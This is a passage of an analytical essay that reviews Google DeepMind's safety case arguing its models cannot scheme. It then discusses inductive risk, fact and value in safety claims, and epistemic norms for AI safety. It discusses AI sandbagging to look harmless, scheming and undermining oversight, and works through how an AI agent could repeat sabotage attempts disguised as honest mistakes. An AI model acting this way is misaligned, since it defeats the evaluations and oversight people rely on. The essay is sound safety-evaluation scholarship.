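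An invented example shows how this weakens good evidence. Suppose a model with top human-level stealth would do as badly on the tests as Gemini 2.5 Pro 10% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the model lacks such stealth is then 9. But the board wants to know about the deployed system. Suppose that if the system had such stealth, there would be a 50% chance that the stealth came from the surrounding software, in which case the model alone would do this badly 90% of the time. The probability of these results if the system has such stealth is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.5, and the ratio falls to 1.8. A reviewer who started at even odds would be 90% confident that the model lacks such stealth, but only 64% confident that the system does. As with a doubtful oracle, more tests of the model alone would soon stop helping, so Google DeepMind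 would do better to test the whole system.

### Did the weighing help?

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said they valued the exercise because it forced them to look at the results from different angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers if time permits.

This verdict is credible because Bloomfield had helped to develop the method and had reason to hope for better. It also fits his and Rushby's earlier statement that the main benefit of confirmation measures is the thinking they require. The outputs probably disappointed the reviewers because calling the support "weak" only summarised doubts they had already listed, such as the narrow awareness tasks and the missing tools.

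A board would also need to know how strong the support has to be. Google DeepMind had published no analysis of how critical the decision was, so the reviewers did their own. They concluded that the possible harm was severe, that many people might be exposed to it, and that nobody could be sure of stopping it in time. They say such a system would have to meet the strictest requirements in the car or aviation industries, and if they are right, weak confirmation is far from enough.

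### Assumptions that the developer had already doubted

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. For instance, Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may be too specific, that they had few human results for comparison, and that companies may try to save money by overseeing AI agents less strictly than they oversee employees. They still expected their conclusion to hold for the near future. The reviewers criticize Google DeepMind for neither estimating the risks these doubts left open nor explaining why it was acceptable to take them. By the tests suggested for the Nimrod's assumptions, Google DeepMind stated its assumptions well but supported them poorly.

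In the safety case, Phuong and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that experts agree a model needs situational awareness to scheme. The reviewers found that one paper supports the claim that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately, but doesn't establish how much. The other also describes ways a misaligned model could go wrong without any, such as exploiting a flaw in how its trainers reward it. The reviewers conclude that the papers show situational awareness is relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but not that "basic" awareness is the right threshold.

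Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, raises a more serious doubt. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out and no technique for detecting it. The safety case considers what would happen if the model were misaligned, so it can't assume the model has no motive to sandbag, since a misaligned model might do so to look harmless. Sandbagging to avoid suspicion also requires some situational awareness. The assumption that the model was trying its best is therefore least reliable when the claim that the model can't scheme is false.

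The reviewers go too far when they fault Google DeepMind for providing "no proof of absence of sandbagging", because nobody has a method that could provide such proof. It would be reasonable to ask for evidence, such as a test of whether extra training on similar tasks brings out abilities the model had not shown.

The conclusion may also go out of date quickly. Phuong and colleagues extend it to the model's immediate successors over about four months, but during that time the company would be trying to improve some of the abilities they report as missing, because a model that understands its situation is more useful to customers. The reviewers want the developer to say in advance what observation would invalidate the safety case.

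### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

The safety case assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It labels the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with no worked examples. They looked for counterexamples to the assumption and described two in detail.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues point out that neither disaster took any skill at covert behaviour. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

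Knight's loss illustrates how fast damage can happen, but it is less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers require for severe harm. By their definition it isn't a counterexample, so CrowdStrike is the only possible counterexample left.

A more basic objection is that CrowdStrike's staff did harm by accident, whereas the safety case is about a model that secretly pursues its own aims. Safeguards may be good at stopping deliberate harm even if they failed to prevent an accident.

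The strength of this objection depends on which claim Google DeepMind meant to make. Its paper is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but the top claim is broader and covers any severe harm the model could cause, even if it were misaligned. The reviewers understood that the company chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, accidents are fair counterexamples, because they show that oversight sometimes fails to prevent severe harm even when there is no scheming.

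Even if the premise covers only deliberate harm, the CrowdStrike outage matters, because the controls that passed a faulty update might also have passed the same update from someone who knew about the fault. A saboteur could release it and then call it a mistake, which takes some stealth but perhaps not much.

Accidents can still make sabotage look easier than it is. Suppose ordinary review lets one harmful change in 10,000 through, with severe results. An industry that makes millions of changes will suffer some disasters, but a saboteur who tries once has a 0.01% chance of success and may get caught if she fails. To do better, she would have to know which faults the reviewers miss. An AI agent might not need that knowledge, because it could try far more often. After 10,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success would be about 63%, if its failures looked like honest mistakes. Google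 DeepMind had noted that AI agents may have more opportunities to do harm than people, and so need less stealth.

The need for stealth also depends on the kind of harm. Nobody has to stay hidden for long to do damage that is over in 45 minutes, but distorting a research programme for a year probably requires long concealment. Neither accident shows that a model could do that without stealth.

The reviewers mention a better example in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had concealed. He presumably hoped to make money, but he deliberately evaded the bank's controls, and the loss was well above $1 billion. This supports Google DeepMind's view that stealth matters, because Kerviel had to hide his trades. It also suggests that the necessary level may be lower than "top human", because he was a fairly junior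 trader, though nobody can settle that until Google DeepMind defines the term.

The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it, but only weakens the premise about deliberate harm. Barrett and colleagues conclude only that the need for top human-level stealth "is not established". To establish it, Google DeepMind could study how many employees who set out to do serious damage succeeded, and how well they had to hide.

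### What Google DeepMind has done since

The published review doesn't say whether Google DeepMind commented on the draft, and it includes no reply from the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changes the status of the argument, but it came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, so it isn't an answer to the published version.

In the new framework, stealth and situational awareness together form a "tracked capability level", a threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches it when the company can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. The company must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google. If a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, the company treats its risk as acceptable. In 2025, these two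 abilities had no such formal role in accepting risk.

The framework's threshold also differs from the one in the safety case. A model meets it if it can get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds easier than top human-level stealth. The 2025 framework already used this lower standard, so it can't be attributed to the reviewers. They also wanted a lower threshold, unless the company could make a stronger case for its oversight.

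It is unclear how the company will decide whether a model has reached the threshold. A commentary by a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls the definition "notably vague" and says the framework doesn't make clear which tests would decide this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) adds that this threshold is arguably the most important of the new ones to get right. If the company uses the same sixteen tasks, the doubts about proxy validity and transfer will apply to a formal decision.

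### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

The reviewers had also worried that a company could have a safety case without the people in charge understanding the risks. Some of them returned to this problem in August 2026, with new co-authors, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They argue that writing a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system. They say this is less true now because people have less time to examine a safety case, and an AI system can write one that seems coherent even if nobody has thought it through.

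They propose two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the understanding behind a decision is sufficient. Whoever writes it has to show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence and fact, and agrees well enough with what outsiders know. The writer also has to list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that aren't strictly true, and show that each is true enough for the decision.

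Google DeepMind's safety case treats a model as either able to scheme or not, although the reviewers had noted that a model might be partly able. This simplification may be harmless when a model fails every task badly, but it is harder to defend when a model solves three of the eleven awareness tasks.

The second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, is a small safety case whose top claim is that the individual decision-maker understands enough to make the decision. It covers the decision, the way the company has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker has to show that they can explain each one, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise it when something changes. They also have to state what they don't understand and whether that matters.

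An executive who has approved an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's argument might be asked what would change if the agent could remember its earlier sessions. An executive who understood the argument would answer that the evidence would be weaker, because most of the awareness tests covered a single session, while one who had read only the conclusion might say that the model had already passed.

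This addresses a part of the normative question that reviews of evidence tend to leave out. A board can't responsibly rely on an assumption if its members don't know they are relying on it. The officials who signed off the Nimrod during a PowerPoint session might have found it hard to explain hazard H73. But an executive could understand the argument about human oversight perfectly even if the oversight itself was poor. The statement could also become a formality that someone else completes.

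So far there is little evidence that the proposal works. The team tried it on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. For the company, they took Google DeepMind's safety case as a starting point. They played the roles themselves. They report that both documents could be written and that the analysis led them to change the imaginary system and its safety case. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet checked whether these are practical or can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one who doesn't.

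## The claim that a system is acceptably safe: can fact and value be separated?

An executive who signs a statement of her own understanding is usually vouching that the system is acceptably safe. The word "acceptably" makes this claim hard to classify. It could mean that the risk is below some limit, which is a matter of fact, or that the risk is low enough to impose on people, which is a judgement about how much harm they should have to tolerate.

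Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, defend the factual reading. Their main example is an AI system that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to have a breathing tube removed. Removing the tube too early or too late can harm the patient. They argue that someone who calls this system acceptably safe is describing how it behaves, for instance how many patients in the test data it wrongly predicted to be ready, and isn't saying that a hospital ought to use it.

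Kaas and Habli think the value judgements are made when somebody sets the requirements and decides what will count as safe enough. After that, whether a lift meets them is a question of fact. An engineer who calls a lift safe enough because its cables are a hundred times stronger than the load requires is citing something she can measure. Someone who replies that the cables ought to be a thousand times stronger is disputing the requirement. Kaas and Habli recognise that "lifts are safe" can still sound like advice to take the lift. They also concede in a footnote that fact and value are hard to separate in practice, because two people may disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient.

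Kaas and Habli also treat the claim as one of knowledge, though fallible knowledge. If a system is safe, someone who reads a good safety case can know that it is, provided she formed her belief through a process that reliably produces true beliefs. She could still be wrong, because a system trained on patients in London might produce wrong results for patients in Tokyo, and nobody can fully explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does.

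The reliability condition is harder to meet than it looks. Habli and other colleagues have written that there is little good evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. If safety cases often lead readers to false beliefs, as the Nimrod's did, then by Kaas and Habli's standard a reader may not know that a system is safe even when it is.

### What the listener needs to hear

The factual reading takes "acceptably safe" to mean only "within the limit that somebody set". It is coherent, and it helps to keep arguments about measurements apart from arguments about limits. But a board can accept the claim in this sense and still wonder whether the limit is right. The board needs to know whether the risk is low enough to impose on patients, and a claim that it is low enough is not purely descriptive. A developer who proves the factual claim and lets the board take it as this second claim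 has left out the argument that the limit is right.

The remedy is to put the limit into the claim and argue for it separately. The developer could claim that the system wrongly predicts readiness in fewer than two in 100 patients like those at this hospital. A second premise would state that it is acceptable for the hospital to impose that risk. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, similarly recommends that scientists who advise governments identify social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several packages of policies for different social goals.

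Kaas and Habli's advice on communication points the same way. They borrow it from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in a cooperative conversation follow certain maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

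Kaas and Habli would use the maxims to judge conversations about safety between people with different knowledge. In one imagined conversation, a regulator asks whether the breathing-tube system will be biased because its inputs include ethnicity, gender and age. The developer replies that these inputs barely affect the predictions. When the regulator asks about a version without them, the developer admits that nobody has trained one and adds that leaving them out might not remove the bias. This is a good answer by the maxim of quality.

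Another of their examples is less convincing. A patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will get his case right. She replies that there are always risks, that the system only assists her and its output matches her clinical judgement, and that she is confident in it. Kaas and Habli consider this sufficient for a patient with no technical background. But the maxim of quantity also requires her to tell him how many patients in 100 the system wrongly classifies as ready, because he can understand that figure without technical knowledge and will bear the harm if the system is wrong about him.

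### Two authorities and one probability

A numerical limit would make the claim clearer, but it might not end disagreement about approval. Suppose the law counts a medical system as safe if it seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000. Two health authorities could accept this limit, read the same safety case, and agree that there is a 0.95 probability that the system meets it, yet still disagree about whether to approve it.

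The two authorities differ about how bad a mistake would be. The first thinks that approving an unsafe system would do ten times as much harm as approving a safe one would do good, and the second thinks it would do 1,000 times as much. If L is the harm and G is the good, the earlier rule is to approve only when the probability that the system is safe exceeds L / (L + G).

| | First authority | Second authority |
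|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is safe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Loss if it is unsafe | 10 × G | 1,000 × G |
| Probability needed for approval | 10 / 11, or 0.909 | 1,000 / 1,001, or 0.999 |
| Average result of approving | a gain of 0.45 × G | a loss of 49.05 × G |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

Neither authority has misread the evidence. The legal limit defines "safe" but doesn't specify how sure an authority must be that the system is safe.

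More evidence could lead both authorities to the same decision. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the second authority needs odds above 1,000 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53 would therefore satisfy both, while unfavourable evidence with a ratio of about a half would make both refuse. Their difference in values affects the decision only while the probability is between 0.909 and 0.999.

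The legislature could also fix the required confidence, say at 99%. Both authorities would then have to refuse, whatever they thought about losses and gains. The first would consider the rule too strict and the second too lax, so they would still disagree about values, but the legislature would have made the value judgement for them. That is often a good arrangement, because legislators are easier for voters to hold to account than engineers are.

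Even then, people who accept the limit may disagree about who should bear the risk. A system could harm one patient in 20,000 overall, well within the limit, while harming one in 2,000 of a group that makes up 5% of patients. Whether the limit should apply to each group or only to the total is a question of fairness that better measurements of the two rates won't answer.

### The argument from inductive risk

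An engineer might hope to avoid this by handing over the evidence and leaving the decision to the authorities. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can do this. Carl Hempel gave the problem its usual name, "inductive risk", which is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues as follows:

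- Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
- Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
- A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
- Therefore: Scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should want to be much surer about the drug. Rudner also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked that question.

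Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. Accepting the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus would then apply too low a standard for a doctor treating the child, while rejecting it would apply too high a standard for a vet treating the monkey. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone whose decision calls for a less strict one. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

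This argument suits AI models well, because one developer may supply the same model to an advertising agency and a hospital. But whether the vaccine contains the virus doesn't depend on who receives it, while a model may be safe at the agency and unsafe at the hospital. The developer would therefore have to report a separate probability for each use, and may not know all the uses.

Rudner had already considered the idea of reporting only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counts this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admits that the view looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks print the laws of electromagnetism without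 giving their probability.

Jeffrey is right that being fairly confident of something differs from accepting a claim about how confident one is. Someone can expect rain without having any opinion on whether her confidence is 0.7. But a safety reviewer has to state her confidence in writing. Suppose she thinks any figure from 0.90 to 0.97 would be reasonable. The first authority would refuse at 0.90 and approve at 0.97, so her choice could determine what happens to patients. She could report the range, but she would still have to choose where it ends. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion on related grounds, arguing that advisers have to make value judgements because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

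A probability also doesn't determine which rule an authority should use to decide. In the approval calculation, the authority chooses the option with the best average result. Jeffrey compares this with Abraham Wald's "minimax" rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Both authorities would refuse under Wald's rule, because the worst outcome of approval is a loss and refusal brings no loss. Jeffrey finds the rule far too pessimistic for general use, but he accepts that extreme caution is sometimes wise and says we lack an account of when.

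### Judgements made before anyone sees a probability

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists face inductive risk long before they accept a hypothesis or report a probability. The main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and looked for cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify some growths, so they voted.

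A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and people may suffer if she is wrong. If she classes them all as cancer, industry may pay for needless regulation. The usual precaution is to hide each animal's dose from the pathologists, but this couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

Dioxin also shows why a fixed limit may not settle a dispute. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, American regulators had set a limit of a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk. Dioxin seems to promote cancer in a different way, so scientists disagreed about whether small doses carried any risk at all. The rat study couldn't resolve this because, with 50 animals at each dose, it could not have detected a rise in cancer of even one percentage point, which is 10,000 times the limit. The scientists therefore had to choose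 an assumption about small doses before anyone could compare dioxin with such a limit.

Douglas agrees with Hempel that whether evidence supports a hypothesis, given a set of background assumptions, involves no value judgement. Choosing those assumptions does involve one when a mistake could harm people. This distinction is similar to the one between the descriptive and the normative question. Douglas also holds that a scientist may consider what would happen if she were wrong, but that wanting dioxin to be safe does not justify finding fewer tumours.

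*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists can avoid such judgements by stating their uncertainty explicitly and wording their findings with care. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. A hedged finding need not include a probability. For example, nobody has to take a risk to accept that "small doses may or may not cause cancer".

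### Grading eight doubtful answers

A hypothetical safety test shows how much these positions differ in practice. A language model answers 1,000 questions about dangerous pathogens, and it passes if no more than five answers are harmful. The grader finds 990 answers plainly harmless and two plainly harmful. The other eight contain general facts that might help an attacker. The model passes with two harmful answers if she classes those eight as harmless, but fails with ten if she classes them as harmful.

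On Rudner's view, anyone who declares that the model has passed is accepting a hypothesis, and should first ask how bad it would be to be wrong. Because the answers concern pathogens, the grader should probably count doubtful ones as harmful, though she could be more lenient if the test were about mild insults.

Jeffrey would have her give each doubtful answer a probability of being harmful and leave the decision to the board. If she gives each one 0.3, the expected number of harmful answers is 2 + 8 × 0.3, or 4.4, which is below the limit. If she gives each one 0.4, it is 5.2, which is above the limit. She may have little basis for choosing between the two figures, so Rudner's reply has some force here.

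Douglas would point out that the board may never learn there was a choice. In a report, "two harmful answers out of 1,000" looks like a plain count. The board can't apply its own view of the stakes to eight answers it has never heard of, so the grader has to consider the stakes herself.

Following Betz, the grader would report that between two and ten answers were harmful, depending on how one classes eight of them, and would attach those eight. People with very different values can accept that statement, and the board can see that the result depends on the doubtful answers. This is the best of the four reports, but the grader still decided which answers to call doubtful. If she had been unsure about another 40, the range would have run from two to 50. With enough doubtful answers, the range would be so wide that nobody could object to it, but it would also be useless to the board.

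*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* presses this point against Betz's own example, arguing that the IPCC has to "translate" scientific claims for its readers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue more generally that scientific enquiry involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Betz is also arguing against a trend. Stamenkovic (2024) observes that philosophers of science have come to see values at work in every phase of research.

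Even so, Betz's method makes the grader's values matter much less. Henschen explains in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* that many theorists accept that value judgements do enter into the justification of hypotheses, and the dispute is about whether they must. A safety board needs to know whether a stricter or more lenient grader would have changed the result. Betz's report would show this without the board having to settle the dispute.

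### What one ought to believe

Values may seem to enter even earlier. Suppose a reviewer agrees that the failed hacking tasks have a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of the claim that the model can't break into a network, but becomes no more confident that it can't. She has made a mistake, so "E supports H" seems to imply something about what she ought to believe, which would make it normative too.

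Judging whether the evidence supports a safety claim involves epistemic norms, which concern what to believe on the evidence. These differ from moral norms, which concern what people owe to each other, and practical norms, which concern what would serve someone's aims. A developer that will go bankrupt unless it releases a model this month has a practical reason to release it, and perhaps even to feel confident about it. A regulator may have a moral reason to refuse a model that is 95% likely to be safe. Neither reason changes how likely the model is to be safe.

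The descriptive question therefore involves norms of reasoning, which stay the same whether a mistake would ruin a belt buckle or kill a thousand people. The normative question includes norms that depend on the stakes. Kaas and Habli allow for both kinds. They count "this system is acceptably safe" as a descriptive claim, and "you should not believe that this system is acceptably safe" as a normative claim about the first.

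The boundary between epistemic and other values isn't perfectly sharp. Douglas is largely persuaded by feminist philosophers who have challenged it, but keeps the distinction as a reminder of which goals a value serves in a particular context. For example, a reviewer may prefer a short safety case because she wants to finish sooner or because errors are easier to find in it, and only the second reason has to do with finding out whether the system is safe.

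### A code of epistemic norms for AI safety

In July 2026 Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a set of such norms. Navaie describes an epistemic norm as a concrete standard that tells researchers when to accept, share or challenge a claim, such as the rule that others must be able to replicate a finding. The proposed code has eight principles, and its demands increase with the use people will make of a claim:

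| Type of claim | What the code requires at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Early, exploratory ideas | Label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Results that guide further research | Plan the analysis in advance, report failures and give others what they need to replicate the work |
| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Have outsiders try to break or replicate the result, and audit the uncertainty |
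| Claims that justify deployment or policy | Follow all eight principles, with documented exceptions for dangerous information |

This scale rests on what Navaie calls evidence-proportionality, the principle that the worse and less reversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence for safety must be. The principle is sensible, but it is the same as Rudner's point about the drug and the belt buckles, and it depends on a judgement about harm. One of the eight principles has almost the same name, "evidence-proportional claims", but requires researchers to match the strength of each claim to its support. That is an epistemic norm in the narrow sense, and Betz could accept it without any view about harm. The similar names could easily lead a reader to mistake a judgement about tolerable harm for a rule of reasoning.

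The last of the eight principles is similarly ambiguous. In Navaie's list of duties it is "epistemic hygiene", which includes separating speculation from fact. In the scoring guide it is "decision relevance", which means telling decision-makers what a claim doesn't imply, when they may rely on it, and what should make them reconsider. Both are useful, but a paper could do well on one and badly on the other.

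Navaie also wants researchers to treat any chance of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until they have exhaustively analysed and reduced it. In the approval calculation, no finite loss raises the required probability to 1, so refusing whenever any chance remained would mean treating the loss as infinite or using a different rule. Navaie's condition is less strict, but Navaie doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. The paper cites aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because AI developers lack the data to calculate such a figure. A board would learn from the code that worse harms require stronger evidence, but not how strong that evidence must be.

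The code is more helpful with the choices that worry Douglas. Navaie aims for "auditability rather than certification", meaning that outsiders should be able to reconstruct and contest a safety claim, even though nobody can guarantee that it is true. In the pathogen test, the developer would have to publish the grading rule before the test, show vetted reviewers any doubtful answers that were too dangerous to publish, and have an independent team check the result. The grader would still have to decide how strict to be, but the board could find out her decision and ask for a different standard.

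There is little evidence so far about how far current research falls short of the code or whether following it would help. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none reported an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Navaie concludes that independent checks can't be common, since the 95% confidence interval for their frequency runs from zero to 28%. That interval allows for the small number of papers, but not for mistakes by the one person who classified them. In a separate trial on eight papers, scores under the code agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but not that claims with higher scores are more often true. Navaie is now extending the first study to at least 30 papers, with a second person to classify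 them.
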